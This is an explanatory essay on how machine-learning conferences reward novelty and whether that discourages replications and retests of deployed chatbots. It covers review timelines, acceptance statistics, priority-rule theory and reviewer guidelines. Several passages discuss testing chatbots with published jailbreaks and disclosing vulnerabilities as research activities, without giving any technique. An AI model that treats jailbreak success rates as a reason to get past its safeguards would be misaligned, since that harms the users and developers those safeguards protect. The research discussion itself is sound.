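# Why machine-learning publication rewards novelty, and what this does to replications and reports of vulnerabilities in deployed models

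## How machine-learning research is published

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn tasks from data instead of following rules written by hand. Chatbots and image generators are its best-known products. Researchers in the field publish most of their important work at a few large annual conferences. Other researchers review each paper and judge, among other things, its novelty, meaning what they consider new in it.

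Some useful research is not meant to be very novel. A researcher may repeat someone else's experiment to see whether the result holds, or try a known way of misleading chatbots on a newly released one. Critics often complain that rewarding researchers for novelty discourages such work, so the public learns less than it should about how AI products fail. This complaint is plausible but needs testing, because many papers are about making models fail, and some of them compete for prizes.

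### Conferences before journals

The most prestigious general machine-learning conferences are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, held in December), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML, in summer) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR, in spring). In machine learning, as in much of computer science, researchers publish their finished work as conference papers, whereas in most sciences they use conferences to discuss work in progress and publish the finished work later in journals. Reviewers read the full conference paper, the organisers accept or reject it, and the accepted version goes into permanent proceedings.

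Speed is one reason machine-learning researchers publish at conferences rather than in journals. An author who met the 6 May deadline in NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* could expect a decision on 24 September, twenty weeks later. Journals take submissions all year, but their reviews can run through several rounds of revision with no fixed end. The other reason is the audience. ICML (2026) counted 20,456 people in person at its meeting in Seoul, against 6,483 in 2019, and sold out of general registration for the first time. Some journal papers now reach a conference audience too. When NeurIPS (2026) announced that 88 journal papers would be presented by their authors at its December meeting, it gave "increased visibility" as one of the purposes.

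### One paper's year

A doctoral student who finishes a machine-learning paper in spring 2026 will probably post it at once as a preprint, a public version that has not been peer reviewed, usually on the server arXiv. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook for the main competition allows this even though review is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers should not learn each other's names. Reviewers must not look for the preprint. The organisers want authors to have the "date-stamp" of a public preprint because credit in the field goes to whoever publishes first. In 2026, reviewers could also count any work that had appeared online by 1 March against a submission, and preprints carried the same weight as journal articles.

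She then submits an anonymous version with at most nine pages of main text. Reviewers for NeurIPS 2026 had from 29 May to 25 June to read it. They rate its quality, clarity, significance and originality, and give it an overall score from 1 to 6. An area chair, a more experienced researcher who oversees a batch of papers, reads the reviews and writes an initial assessment of what the authors would have to answer.

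On 22 July the student sees all of this and has five days to respond. She may write up to 10,000 characters to each reviewer and may report new results, but she may not upload a revised paper, and the reviewers base their recommendations on the version from May. She then has a week of discussion with the reviewers and the area chair, who talk for another week without her. The area chair makes the decision with a senior colleague, and the student hears in late September.

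About three papers in four are rejected, and their authors usually revise them and submit to the next conference. *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, by Huang, Mairal and colleagues, sets that conference's deadline at 22 January, four months after the NeurIPS decision. A student whose paper NeurIPS rejected could not have saved time by sending it to both at once, because NeurIPS forbids authors to submit the same work to another archival venue while its review is running. If ICML accepts the paper, she will present it no earlier than the end of July 2027, almost fifteen months after she first submitted it. That delay is a nuisance for a theorem, but it can make a test of a particular chatbot obsolete, since the developer may have replaced the chatbot by then.

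### How many papers get in

The main track is a conference's principal competition for papers and carries the most prestige. Submissions to NeurIPS's main track rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICML grew faster. Its submissions roughly doubled between 2025 and 2026, although the 2025 count leaves out papers that the organisers turned away without review and the 2026 count may include them. The 2025 totals appear in an email from the organisers, reproduced in the forum thread *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming!*, and match those in *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* by Paper Copilot, a website that collects conference statistics.

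In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) counted 2,978 ICLR submissions in 2021 and 18,790 in 2026. These are the best figures for ICLR, though they come from outside the conference. CVPR, the main computer-vision conference, is similar in size, with more than 16,000 submissions for 2026 (Computer Vision Foundation, *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI*, 2026).

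| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% | NeurIPS |
| ICML 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 26.9% | Paper Copilot |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% | ICML |
| ICLR 2026 | 18,790 | – | 30.4% (all papers, 2021–2026) | Xu and colleagues |
| CVPR 2026 | 16,092 | 4,089 | 25.4% | Computer Vision Foundation |

In 2025, NeurIPS rejected papers based on judgements of the papers themselves. The chairs accepted comfortably fewer papers than the venue could hold, and NeurIPS describes the effect of space on its decisions as negligible. However, Su and Su warn in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the pool of high-quality reviewers has grown much more slowly than the number of submissions. NeurIPS had 20,518 reviewers in 2025, and its chairs also had to take on more first-time area chairs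 than before.

### What an acceptance is worth

Institutions treat acceptances as achievements before anyone knows whether the papers will prove useful. Aarhus University's *Major success at ICML 2026 with 13 accepted papers* describes the thirteen papers and a tutorial as "a major research milestone". The Munich Center for Machine Learning counted 110 papers by its researchers at NeurIPS 2026, listing 94 in the main track and 16 in workshops (MCML, 2026).

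Acceptance at a leading conference ordinarily brings researchers money and standing, as a dispute in March 2026 showed. NeurIPS had published a rule that excluded institutions under US sanctions, many of them Chinese, and then apologised and rewrote it. According to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, the China Association for Science and Technology responded by refusing applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026, and said it would no longer recognise that year's NeurIPS papers as "representative research outputs" in its evaluations. The China Computer Federation threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences.

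Conference papers are also known to help people earn doctorates and get hired, though this benefit is harder to quantify. Many students build a thesis from a few conference papers, and employers hiring researchers often look for papers at the same few conferences. A student with three or four years of funding can attempt only a limited number of papers, which gives her a reason to choose projects that reviewers will like.

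### Other places to publish

A large conference runs smaller tracks beside its main one. NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* page lists calls for evaluations and datasets, position papers (which argue for a view) and reproducibility. Authors have to guess which track suits their work before they submit, because NeurIPS does not let them move a paper between its paper tracks or submit it to more than one.

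Workshops are one-day meetings on a single subject, attached to the conference. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals and typically leaves each to advertise its own call for papers. Many are non-archival, so a paper there does not enter the permanent record and its authors may still submit it to a main track. This makes workshops suitable for early or modest results, but it also means that a workshop paper adds little to a CV.

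Journals, chiefly the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and the newer *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, offer a slower route to publication without submission deadlines. Computer-security researchers have their own conferences, including the USENIX Security Symposium and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Their field developed around finding flaws in real products, so a paper about a weakness in a commercial system seems less odd there than it might at NeurIPS.

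### Robustness, replication, refutation, vulnerability report

Robustness is how well a model keeps behaving as intended when given hostile or unusual inputs. For example, a car's camera system is robust in this respect if it still recognises a stop sign with snow or stickers on it.

A replication is a repeat of an earlier study to see whether its result holds. Another team might train the sign recogniser again from the published description and check whether it reaches the published accuracy. A refutation is a paper showing that a published claim is wrong or much weaker than stated. For example, one group might show that another group's defence, reported to stop 95 attacks in 100, stops only 10 once the attacker knows the defence is there. A failed replication can become a refutation, but refuters often devise a new test to make their case, which gives their paper some novelty that a plain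 replication rarely has.

A vulnerability report describes a specific weakness in a specific system, for example that one airline's booking chatbot will disclose another passenger's itinerary. Such reports often concern a deployed model, meaning one that the public or paying customers can use, with whatever safeguards the developer has added. Researchers who publish them have a duty that does not apply to other papers. NeurIPS tells authors who expose a security flaw to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures, which usually means telling the developer first and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay.

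### Four things "new" can mean

Suppose a company releases a chatbot on Monday, and by Friday the student has tested it with a published collection of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should refuse. If she reports that 40% of them succeed, is her study new?

The system she tested is new, and nobody had measured how often jailbreaks work on it. Other people wrote the jailbreaks and worked out how to score the answers, and researchers have studied the problem for years, so neither her method nor her problem is new. Whether her finding is new depends on earlier results. If about forty in a hundred jailbreaks also worked on the company's previous chatbot, a reviewer may well reply that anyone would have guessed her result. If only five in a hundred did, or if she can explain why certain safeguards fail and others hold, she has learned something that most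 reviewers would call new.

NeurIPS encourages "in-depth analysis of existing methods" that yields new insights into their limitations or behaviour, so a paper doesn't need to introduce a new method. But a paper that only reports a new chatbot's score on an existing jailbreak test falls short of an in-depth analysis. ICML area chairs also weigh a paper's contribution "relative to prior works", and there is already a lot of prior work on jailbreaks. A hospital deciding whether to buy the chatbot still needs its score, even if the test is ten years old.

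Papers that introduce a new method of attack are easier to justify publishing. One of the accepted CVPR papers that the Computer Vision Foundation named as award candidates in 2026 is about finding out whether a particular item was in an image generator's training data. The paper describes its framework as "the first" of its kind. So the field does not reject papers simply because they report problems with models. If there is a bias, it should be against papers that apply known tests to new systems, and a count of attack papers would not reveal it.

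Reviewers also have a good reason to be wary of reruns. If the student ran the same test on six more chatbots and wrote a paper about each, the results would come close to what Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, call "thinly sliced contributions": many papers with small variations on one theme, which use up reviewers' time without necessarily advancing the field. Each paper might matter to people who use that chatbot, but that does not mean each deserves several expert reviewers and a place in the main track.

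### Three places to lose a result

A student who expects reviewers to find a replication unoriginal may never start it, and may work on a new attack instead. Replications lost this way are the hardest to measure because no archive records the studies that people decided against. Their absence is also easy to blame on the wrong cause, since the student might equally have dropped the idea because of the cost of access or a confidentiality agreement with an employer.

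Reviewers may also reject the work after a researcher has done it. How much outsiders can learn about these rejections depends on the conference. Zhu, Yin and Zhang (2025) explain in *Survivors, Complainers, and Borderliners* that ICLR releases reviews and decisions for every submission, while NeurIPS typically releases them only for accepted papers and for rejected ones whose authors agree. Few agree. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* includes 251 rejected papers, out of more than 16,000 that were not accepted. Researchers' own accounts are a poor substitute. In the forum posts that Zhu and colleagues collected about ICLR and several language-processing conferences, 57 to 63 per cent of the papers with a reported outcome had been accepted, compared with a true average of about 30 per cent. The rejected authors who did post had unusually high scores for rejected papers, so readers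 of these threads would learn much more about near misses than about ordinary rejections.

Finally, a researcher may publish and get no response. An accepted paper can go unnoticed when a single conference accepts 6,552 papers, and a preprint can stay online for years without a citation or a reply from the model's developer. A rejected paper can still get attention if its preprint is already public, since a journalist or the company's own engineers may pick it up.

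## Why the first to find something gets the credit

Under the priority rule, whoever publishes a discovery first gets the credit, and people who reach the same result later get little or none. This norm is much older than conference review, and a student who drops a replication because reviewers may find it unoriginal is responding to it. Charles Darwin rushed to publish *On the Origin of Species* so that Alfred Russel Wallace would not beat him to it, according to *How evolution can change science for the better* (ASU News, 2021).

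In 1957 the sociologist Robert Merton asked why otherwise dignified scientists fought so hard over who had made a discovery first, as Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz did over calculus. He answered that scientists regard a discovery as the property of the person who made it, as Rubin and Schneider summarise in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (2021). Anyone can use a published finding for free, but the finder can keep the recognition, such as a prize, a promotion or a disease named after her. In *Novelty vs. Replicability*, the philosopher Felipe Romero (2017) adds that since the twentieth century scientists have established priority through peer-reviewed publication, and that a prestigious journal brings them more credit. Machine-learning researchers use the leading conferences for the same purpose.

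The rule has an obvious use. A scientist who can earn credit only by publishing has a reason to tell other people what she has found. Remco Heesen, another philosopher, shows with a game-theoretic model in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* that this reason can be enough by itself, even if nobody enforces a duty to share. ("Communism" here is Merton's word for the norm of sharing results.)

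In practice the credit goes to whoever colleagues believe was first. Social scientists call one model of neighbourhood segregation the Schelling model, after Thomas Schelling. Rubin and Schneider point out that James Sakoda had published a more general version one issue before Schelling's, in the same journal. Schelling later developed his ideas in a book for a much broader audience, which seems to have helped attach his name to the model.

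### Why rivals for a prize spread out

Competition for credit can make a scientific community more successful than disinterested curiosity would. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule. They can use X-ray photographs, which they all consider more promising, or build models by guesswork. If each chemist picks the more promising method, they all use X-rays, and they all fail if X-rays don't work on this molecule.

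Chemists who want a prize for finding the structure behave differently. Kitcher assumed that if a method succeeds, everyone using it is equally likely to win the prize. Once the X-ray group is crowded, a chemist can improve her odds by joining the smaller group, even though she thinks its method is less likely to succeed.

In the simplest version of the model, a method's chance of success depends on the number of people using it, *n*:

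chance of success = *p* × (1 − e^(−*kn*))

Here *p* is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited workers, and *k* measures how quickly extra workers help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 chemists can choose between a method with a *p* of 0.5 and one with a *p* of 0.3, and that *k* is 0.1 for both. If everyone uses the better method, the community has a 50% chance of finding the structure. If each chemist picks the method that gives them the better chance of winning the prize, they stop switching when 63 use the better method and 37 the other, and the chance rises to 79%. The best possible split, 53 to 47, would add only about a third of a percentage point.

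Kitcher's result assumes, among other simplifications, that the chemists know the odds and that at most one of the two methods will deliver the answer. He also found that when a method needs many workers before it shows any promise, self-interest can keep everyone in a large community on the popular method, because no single chemist gains by leaving it. A laboratory director may get around this by moving a whole group at once.

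The model gives a good reason to reward people for trying a different approach. But Kitcher assumed that the chemists would recognise a correct answer when they saw it, so the model gives no reason to reward anyone for checking answers.

### Why the runner-up gets nothing

Kitcher took the prize for granted. Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), tried to explain why it should go only to the first to succeed, however close the others were. That looks unfair, since a team that finishes a week late may have worked just as hard and as well. His explanation assumes that the first discovery of something brings society a large benefit, while the second "brings nothing at all", a phrase Romero quotes from Strevens's later work.

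Suppose two teams are trying to develop a vaccine by different approaches, and people need only one vaccine. The faster team succeeds with probability 0.8 and the slower one with probability 0.5 (these numbers are also invented), and neither result affects the other. The slower team helps people only if it succeeds and the faster team fails, which happens one time in ten. A funder who rewarded the slower team for every success would reward it five times as often as it helped anyone. Under the priority rule, it gets credit only when it comes first, so a scientist deciding whether to join it has the same chance of getting credit as the team has of helping people.

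Strevens concluded that the priority rule is especially good at dividing researchers among projects. It draws more of them to promising projects than a scheme that rewards each project according to its prospects, while still leaving some to try the others. Rubin and Schneider doubt that the rule works so well in real communities, where individual scientists give credit as they happen to hear about discoveries. In their model, people well placed in the social network can get credit that others deserve, and the rule can draw effort away from where it would do the most good.

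A second discovery may be useful because it agrees with the first. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton wrote in 1963 that when several people make the same discovery, they help confirm that it is true and make other scientists more likely to take it up promptly. If a new vaccine might not work, for example, people have good reason to want it tested again.

### What happens when findings may be wrong

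In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments that seemed to be evidence of extrasensory perception. In one, people remembered words better if they were going to practise them later. More than 1,000 people took part, and two editors and four reviewers assessed the paper before the leading journal in social psychology published it. Most researchers were suspicious but found it difficult to show what had gone wrong.

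Romero uses this case to explain what the priority rule leaves out. Reviewers can check whether an experiment looks sound, but they do not repeat it, so authors get credit before anyone knows whether the result will hold. Someone who repeats the experiment later can expect little credit because they were not first. Strevens's premise holds only if the first finding is replicable, since a false discovery does not bring society the benefit its author was credited for. Romero concludes that the rule may spread researchers efficiently across new projects but is bad at producing well-tested theories.

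Romero cites two checks of published work. In a large project that repeated psychology experiments, only about 39% of the findings held up. Scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to replicate 53 landmark papers in cancer research and succeeded with 11% of them. They also found that other researchers had cited the failed papers about as often as the successful ones, so the authors had lost little by being wrong. Romero limits his argument mainly to fields that rely on controlled experiments. Much of machine learning fits that description, because researchers typically train or test models under conditions they choose. But machine-learning results could fail more or less often than those in psychology and cancer biology.

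The same rule may also make the original work less reliable. Heesen (2018), in *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable*, argues that scientists who seek credit will favour speed and impact over making their results reproducible. He uses a rational-choice model to identify conditions sufficient for this to happen, and considers them plausible for a wide range of research.

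A much simpler example than his, also with invented numbers, shows the trade-off. A careful researcher spends a year on each paper, and nine in ten of her findings would replicate. A hurried colleague spends eight months on each, and half of his would replicate. If reviewers cannot tell the difference, he publishes three papers in two years to her two and gets 50% more credit. On average, his papers add 1.5 sound findings and 1.5 false ones, while hers add 1.8 sound findings and 0.2 false ones. He would lose some of that credit if a replication failed, but somebody would need a reason to attempt one.

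Higginson and Munafo (2016), in *Current incentives for scientists lead to underpowered studies with erroneous conclusions*, make a related argument about the size of studies. An underpowered study is too small to reliably detect the effect being tested, but a researcher can run several with the resources needed for one good study.

In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016), Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath used a computer simulation of competing laboratories to argue that careless methods can spread even if nobody cheats or chooses to be careless. In the simulation, a laboratory that puts more effort into each study reports fewer false effects but finishes fewer studies. The laboratories that publish most are the most likely to train the people who set up new ones, and those people copy their methods. Over many generations, effort falls and the share of false findings rises. When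 the laboratories also replicate one another's studies, the decline slows but does not stop.

That result depends on students inheriting their supervisors' habits and on publications determining who gets a laboratory. The second condition nearly holds in machine learning, because conference papers count for so much in hiring. The first is less certain, because researchers can learn better methods from outside their group, and a conference can require everyone to use them at once.

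Romero and Heesen assume that scientists respond to credit, as most do to some degree. Smaldino and McElreath do not need that assumption, because new laboratories in their simulation inherit the methods of the laboratories that publish most. Romero's argument bears most directly on replications. Heesen, Higginson and Munafo, and Smaldino and McElreath mainly address the quality of new work, but their arguments also suggest that replications are more valuable, because hurried research leaves more errors to find.

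### Choosing between a new method and a retest

Suppose that a doctoral student has two ideas. She could develop a new method of protecting chatbots against jailbreaks, or she could retest a recently updated chatbot with jailbreaks that other people have published. If she cares only about credit, she can compare the projects with a simple formula:

expected credit per month = chance of acceptance × credit if accepted ÷ months of work

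All the numbers in the table are invented, although 0.25 is close to the share of main-track papers that NeurIPS accepts.

| Project | Chance of acceptance | Credit if accepted | Months of work | Expected credit per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 0.25 | 10 | 6 | 0.42 |
| Retest | 0.10 | 4 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Retest, if reviewers treat it like an average paper | 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |

She can expect about twice as much credit per month from the new method as from the retest. The retest becomes the better choice once its chance of acceptance passes about 0.21, even though an accepted retest would still bring her less than half as much credit as an accepted new method. Because a retest takes so much less time, it can be worth choosing even if her colleagues admire it less, as long as reviewers accept retests nearly as often as new methods. If its chance of acceptance stayed at 0.10,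 she would have to finish it in less than a month for it to be the better choice.

A student who needs only one more paper to graduate may prefer retests. In six months she could do three, which would give her a 27% chance of at least one acceptance if the decisions were independent, compared with 25% for the new method. Her supervisor might still object that three small papers look worse on a CV than one large one.

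Rejection is also worse for her if she chose the retest. A retest may be out of date by the time she revises it and submits it to the next conference, while a new method will still be new unless someone else has published it.

The 0.10 is made up, so the formula cannot show whether reviewers are harder on retests. Students also do not choose projects for credit alone. Some will do the retest because they think the public should know the answer, and others will avoid it because they would find it boring.

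### When a second test is not a second discovery

The idea that a second discovery adds little fits Kitcher's example of the chemists. The molecule they study has one structure that doesn't change, so the second chemist to report it mostly repeats what the others already know.

A chatbot's developer, by contrast, can change it at any time. Suppose a student finds in March that 40 of 100 published jailbreaks work on a company's chatbot. Over the summer, the company replaces the underlying model and adds safeguards. When another student tries the same 100 jailbreaks in September, she is testing a different system, and she may find that 5 of them work, or 60. Anyone deciding in September whether to use the chatbot needs her figure more than the earlier one.

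Strevens distinguished "winner-confers-all" benefits, which come only from the first success, from additive ones, where a later success brings a benefit of its own (noted by Mayo-Wilson, 2013, in a set of discussion questions on Strevens's paper). Tests of successive versions of a chatbot seem to bring additive benefits. If they do, Strevens's defence of the priority rule gives conferences no reason to value the September study less for coming later.

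Some retests still add little. If two groups try the same jailbreaks on the same version in the same week, the second mostly confirms the first. A retest is most useful when the old result is a poor guide to the new system and someone will act on the answer, such as a hospital that would cancel its contract if more than a few jailbreaks worked. Developers can change a system without telling outsiders, and a retest may then be the easiest way for outsiders to find out how much it has changed.

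The September student therefore comes second if reviewers think the first student discovered that published jailbreaks work on chatbots. If they think the discovery was how often those jailbreaks work on one particular system, she is the first to answer her question.

But conferences may be the wrong place to reward such work, even if it is valuable. A city pays technicians to test its drinking water regularly, whether or not the readings are interesting, and nobody expects them to publish each one in a chemistry journal. Routine tests of chatbots could work the same way, with the results posted on a public website within days instead of the twenty weeks that a NeurIPS decision takes.

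For this to work, somebody has to pay the testers. Romero argues in *The Division of Replication Labor* (2022) that nobody in the behavioural, social and biomedical fields with replication problems is explicitly responsible for confirming results or rewarded for it, and he calls for a reward system that would change this. Some technology companies pay outsiders who report flaws, but a tester who finds that the safeguards hold would usually earn nothing, although customers would like to know that too.

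Routine testing can also produce results novel enough for a conference. A group that tested every version of several chatbots for two years might discover that safeguards tend to weaken whenever developers add a particular kind of feature, which almost any reviewer would consider new. The group would first have to run dozens of tests that no conference would have accepted individually.

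## How reviewers judge novelty

NeurIPS and ICML both tell reviewers that a paper can be original without introducing a new method. If reviewers follow that instruction, a careful retest of a chatbot should have a reasonable chance of acceptance, and a student has less reason to drop it for a new method. But researchers who work on practical applications complain that reviewers often judge papers by narrower standards.

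### What conferences ask reviewers to look for

NeurIPS (2026) asks reviewers to judge originality by considering whether a paper introduces new tasks, problem framings, metrics or methods, and whether it deepens understanding of existing methods. It describes a paper that provides new insights by evaluating existing methods as "equally valuable". ICML (2026) uses almost the same wording.

Under these instructions, a retest does best if it explains why some safeguards fail and others work. A retest that only reports a score may still do well on significance, because NeurIPS asks reviewers to consider whether a paper provides "unique data" when they rate significance, and perhaps nobody else has tested that version of the chatbot.

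ICML has changed how its reviewers report on originality. ICML's *Review Form* (2022) listed relevance, novelty, soundness, completeness and writing as the five things the senior reviewer wanted an opinion on. In 2025, ICML invited reviewers to comment on originality in a field for other strengths and weaknesses. In 2026, reviewers had to rate originality from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) and justify any rating below 3. ICML also broadened its examples of originality, replacing "application to a new domain" with "application to a real-world use case".

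ICML defines its overall recommendations mainly by soundness and impact, so the originality rating does not settle the outcome. A paper earns an "accept" if it is technically solid and has a high impact on at least one sub-area of AI. The clearest reference to a lack of originality is in the definition of a strong reject, which gives "well-known results" as one example of grounds. A replication that confirms a famous finding might fit that description, but a retest of a new chatbot does not, because nobody yet knows the result.

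ICLR asks reviewers whether a paper contributes new knowledge of value to the community, and tells them that this doesn't require better results than every earlier system. In 2022 and 2023 its reviewers also scored technical and empirical novelty separately. Roughly speaking, a new algorithm is technically novel and a surprising measurement is empirically novel, so a retest could score low on technical novelty and high on empirical novelty. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2022 Venue Overview* includes both scores for 3,422 submissions. From 2024, ICLR's published scores cover soundness, presentation and contribution instead.

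Anyone could use the older scores to check whether technical novelty helped a paper get accepted more than empirical novelty did. Xu and colleagues used the scores for 8,222 papers in their study of research topics, but did not report how the scores related to acceptance. The comparison would need care, because a reviewer who likes a paper may give it high marks for everything.

Some conferences have put more weight on novelty. In 2025, reviewers at WWW and KDD, conferences on the web and data mining, scored only novelty and technical quality, as Zhu and colleagues note, and gave no overall score. AISTATS, a smaller conference on AI and statistics, asks for separate assessments of soundness, significance and novelty. An earlier version of its *Reviewer Guidelines* told reviewers to prefer solid papers that explore new territory over papers that advance the state of the art "only incrementally".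 An undated, unofficial copy of a NeurIPS *Review Template* contains nearly the same sentence. If the copy is accurate, some of today's senior reviewers may have learned to review under that instruction.

### Negative results have to be surprising

Authors submitting to NeurIPS in 2026 had to choose a contribution type, which nobody could change afterwards. Most papers belong to the general type. Another type is for negative results, which are findings that a method or hypothesis failed. NeurIPS sets a "high" bar for the originality of these results, which should contradict a widely held belief.

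NeurIPS gives the example of a proof that a linear classifier, which separates two groups with a straight line, cannot separate groups whose boundary is curved. The proof could be rigorous, clear and important, but it would not be original, because readers would already know the result or not be surprised by it. Authors must also analyse why a method failed, although they don't have to offer a remedy.

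A high bar makes sense because most ideas fail somewhere, and a conference that accepted every failed experiment would have room for little else. But requiring surprise makes acceptance depend on an experiment's result. Suppose ten groups each repeat a different well-known experiment, and nine confirm the original result while one contradicts it. The group that found the contradiction can submit it as a surprising negative result. The other nine have to use the general type and persuade reviewers that a confirmation offers new insight. If only the contradiction is accepted, someone who reads only accepted papers may conclude that well-known results are less reliable than they are.

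A test in which every jailbreak fails is harder to classify, because it is a negative result about the jailbreaks but good news about the chatbot. Reviewers might find it surprising if they expected the chatbot to be vulnerable, and obvious if its developer had just announced stronger safeguards.

### What successful authors emphasise

Authors write partly to please reviewers, so their papers show what they think reviewers want. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and labelled the values in every sentence. They counted as a value any property that a paper presents as desirable, such as speed or fairness.

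The team started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature. They worked through ten papers together, adding new values by discussion until everyone agreed, and then labelled more than 3,500 sentences across the full set of papers. For 40% of the papers, two people did the labelling. They agreed 87% of the time, although a measure of agreement on the values in each paper was a moderate 0.45.

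| Value | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalization (working well on varied data or tasks) | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

By contrast, only 15% of the papers explained how the project met a need in society, and only two mentioned that the work might do harm.

Novelty came sixth, even though the team counted implicit claims such as "we propose" as well as explicit ones. Authors who stressed novelty mostly meant a new method or theoretical result. Very few promoted their paper for using an existing method in a new domain, and few openly criticised other people's datasets, methods or goals. One of the team's randomly chosen examples of novelty, from an attack paper, makes a claim that a student running a known attack on a new chatbot couldn't make: "To our knowledge, this is the first attack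 algorithm proposed for this threat model."

The study has no rejected papers for comparison, so it cannot show that novelty helped the accepted ones. If 77% of rejected papers also emphasised novelty, doing so made no difference to acceptance. Highly cited papers may also be unusual among accepted ones. The newest papers in the sample are from 2019, before the current instructions. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to other areas of computer science, but leaves to future work whether papers expressing particular values are cited more.

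### Why applied papers seem unoriginal

*Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning* (Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens when researchers develop a method for a practical problem, such as mapping farmland from satellite images. Reviewers ask them to test the method on standard collections of photographs, which have little to do with farmland. Reviewers may also dismiss agriculture as a niche, or count the method's simplicity against it, even though people who map large areas on limited computers need something simple.

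Reviewers also call methods for practical problems "not innovative", because these methods often combine or adapt existing techniques. Rolnick and colleagues find one comment surprisingly common: "if this method really works so well, then someone must have done it before." A reviewer who reasons like this treats a method's success as evidence that it isn't new, without finding an earlier paper that used it.

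Rolnick and colleagues argue from experience and do not count how often any of this happens. They blame how reviewers interpret the instructions more than the instructions themselves. They recommend that reviewers treat a new combination of methods or a new task as original. NeurIPS now gives similar advice for papers that authors label "use-inspired", and tells reviewers to expect unfamiliar datasets. It still asks for an explanation of why particular choices work, so that other researchers can learn from these papers.

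Reviewers would probably raise some of the same objections to a test of known jailbreaks on a hospital's chatbot, because it concerns one product and the method is old. But Rolnick and colleagues mainly defend new methods and tasks that come out of practical work. They accept that papers applying existing techniques to a narrow problem often belong in specialist journals, so their argument does not support publishing a routine retest in the main track.

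They also want at least some reviewers of applied papers to know the application. Conferences often match papers to reviewers by keyword, which works badly for ambiguous words such as "forest", which can mean woodland or a random forest, a statistical method. There is some evidence that better matching helps. Xu and colleagues report that the organisers of ACL 2023, a language-processing conference, deliberately matched reviewers to types of contribution, and that an earlier disadvantage for less mainstream types did not persist.

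### When two committees disagree

In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS sent some of its submissions to two independent committees. Lorig (2026), in *Publishing Without Journals*, writes that the experiments showed a second committee would have rejected roughly half the accepted papers. Lorig wants to replace journals with an open archive, so he has a reason to stress how unreliable review is, but the two experiments are among the most direct evidence on the subject.

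Suppose two committees each accept 25 of the same 100 papers, about the usual rate. If they agree on half of their acceptances, both accept about 12 papers, each accepts 13 that the other rejects, and both reject the remaining 62. Committees that chose at random would agree on only about 6 acceptances, so reviewers' judgements clearly have something in common. But a paper rejected by one committee would still have about a one-in-six chance of being accepted by the other. In a study of the 2014 experiment, cited by Xu and colleagues, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence attributed half of the variation in scores to subjective judgement.

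Disagreement among reviewers affects new methods as well as retests, so it would not by itself put retests at a disadvantage. Retests would be at a disadvantage if reviewers could more easily find a reason to reject them, and "not novel" is an obvious candidate. A reviewer can raise this objection in one sentence by naming a similar earlier paper. In the five days NeurIPS gives her to respond, an author can answer a complaint about missing evidence with another experiment, but she cannot make her idea newer.

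Xu and colleagues' figures for ICLR from 2021 to 2026 suggest how much an objection about novelty could matter. If one of a paper's four reviewers takes off two points for lack of novelty, the average score falls by half a point. In 2024 and 2025, ICLR reviewers could choose only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, so a two-point deduction could be a single step on the scale.

| Average score without the objection | Papers accepted at that score | Average score with the objection | Papers accepted at that score |
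|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 73.5% | 5.5 | 48.0% |
| 5.5 | 48.0% | 5.0 | 29.6% |
| 5.0 | 29.6% | 4.5 | 15.4% |
| 4.5 | 15.4% | 4.0 | 5.3% |

A paper with an average of 6 would go from likely acceptance to roughly even odds. One with an average of 4.5 would lose only ten percentage points, because it had little chance anyway. These rates come from different papers, so they do not show what would happen to one paper if a reviewer changed her mind. Any other objection worth two points would have the same effect. The table therefore supports only one part of the hypothesis, which is that one reviewer can tip a borderline decision. It does not show whether reviewers complain about novelty more often, or with less justification, than about other things.

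An experiment in psychology gives some reason to doubt that reviewers can tell whether work is new. Lorig describes how Peters and Ceci (1982) took twelve articles that prestigious journals had already published and resubmitted them to the same journals, replacing the authors' affiliations with invented, less impressive ones. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. Nine of the articles went through review again, and the journals rejected eight, mostly for "serious methodological flaws" rather than for lack of novelty.

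ICLR's public reviews would allow a better test in machine learning. A researcher could collect retests and new methods with similar borderline scores, label the objections in each review, and see whether complaints about novelty predict rejection better than other complaints do. Reviews of the same papers by two independent committees would be even more useful. If both committees say a paper lacks novelty, the objection probably reflects something in the paper. The objection may depend more on the reviewer if the committees agree about the paper's experiments but disagree about its novelty.

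### Whether the topic matters

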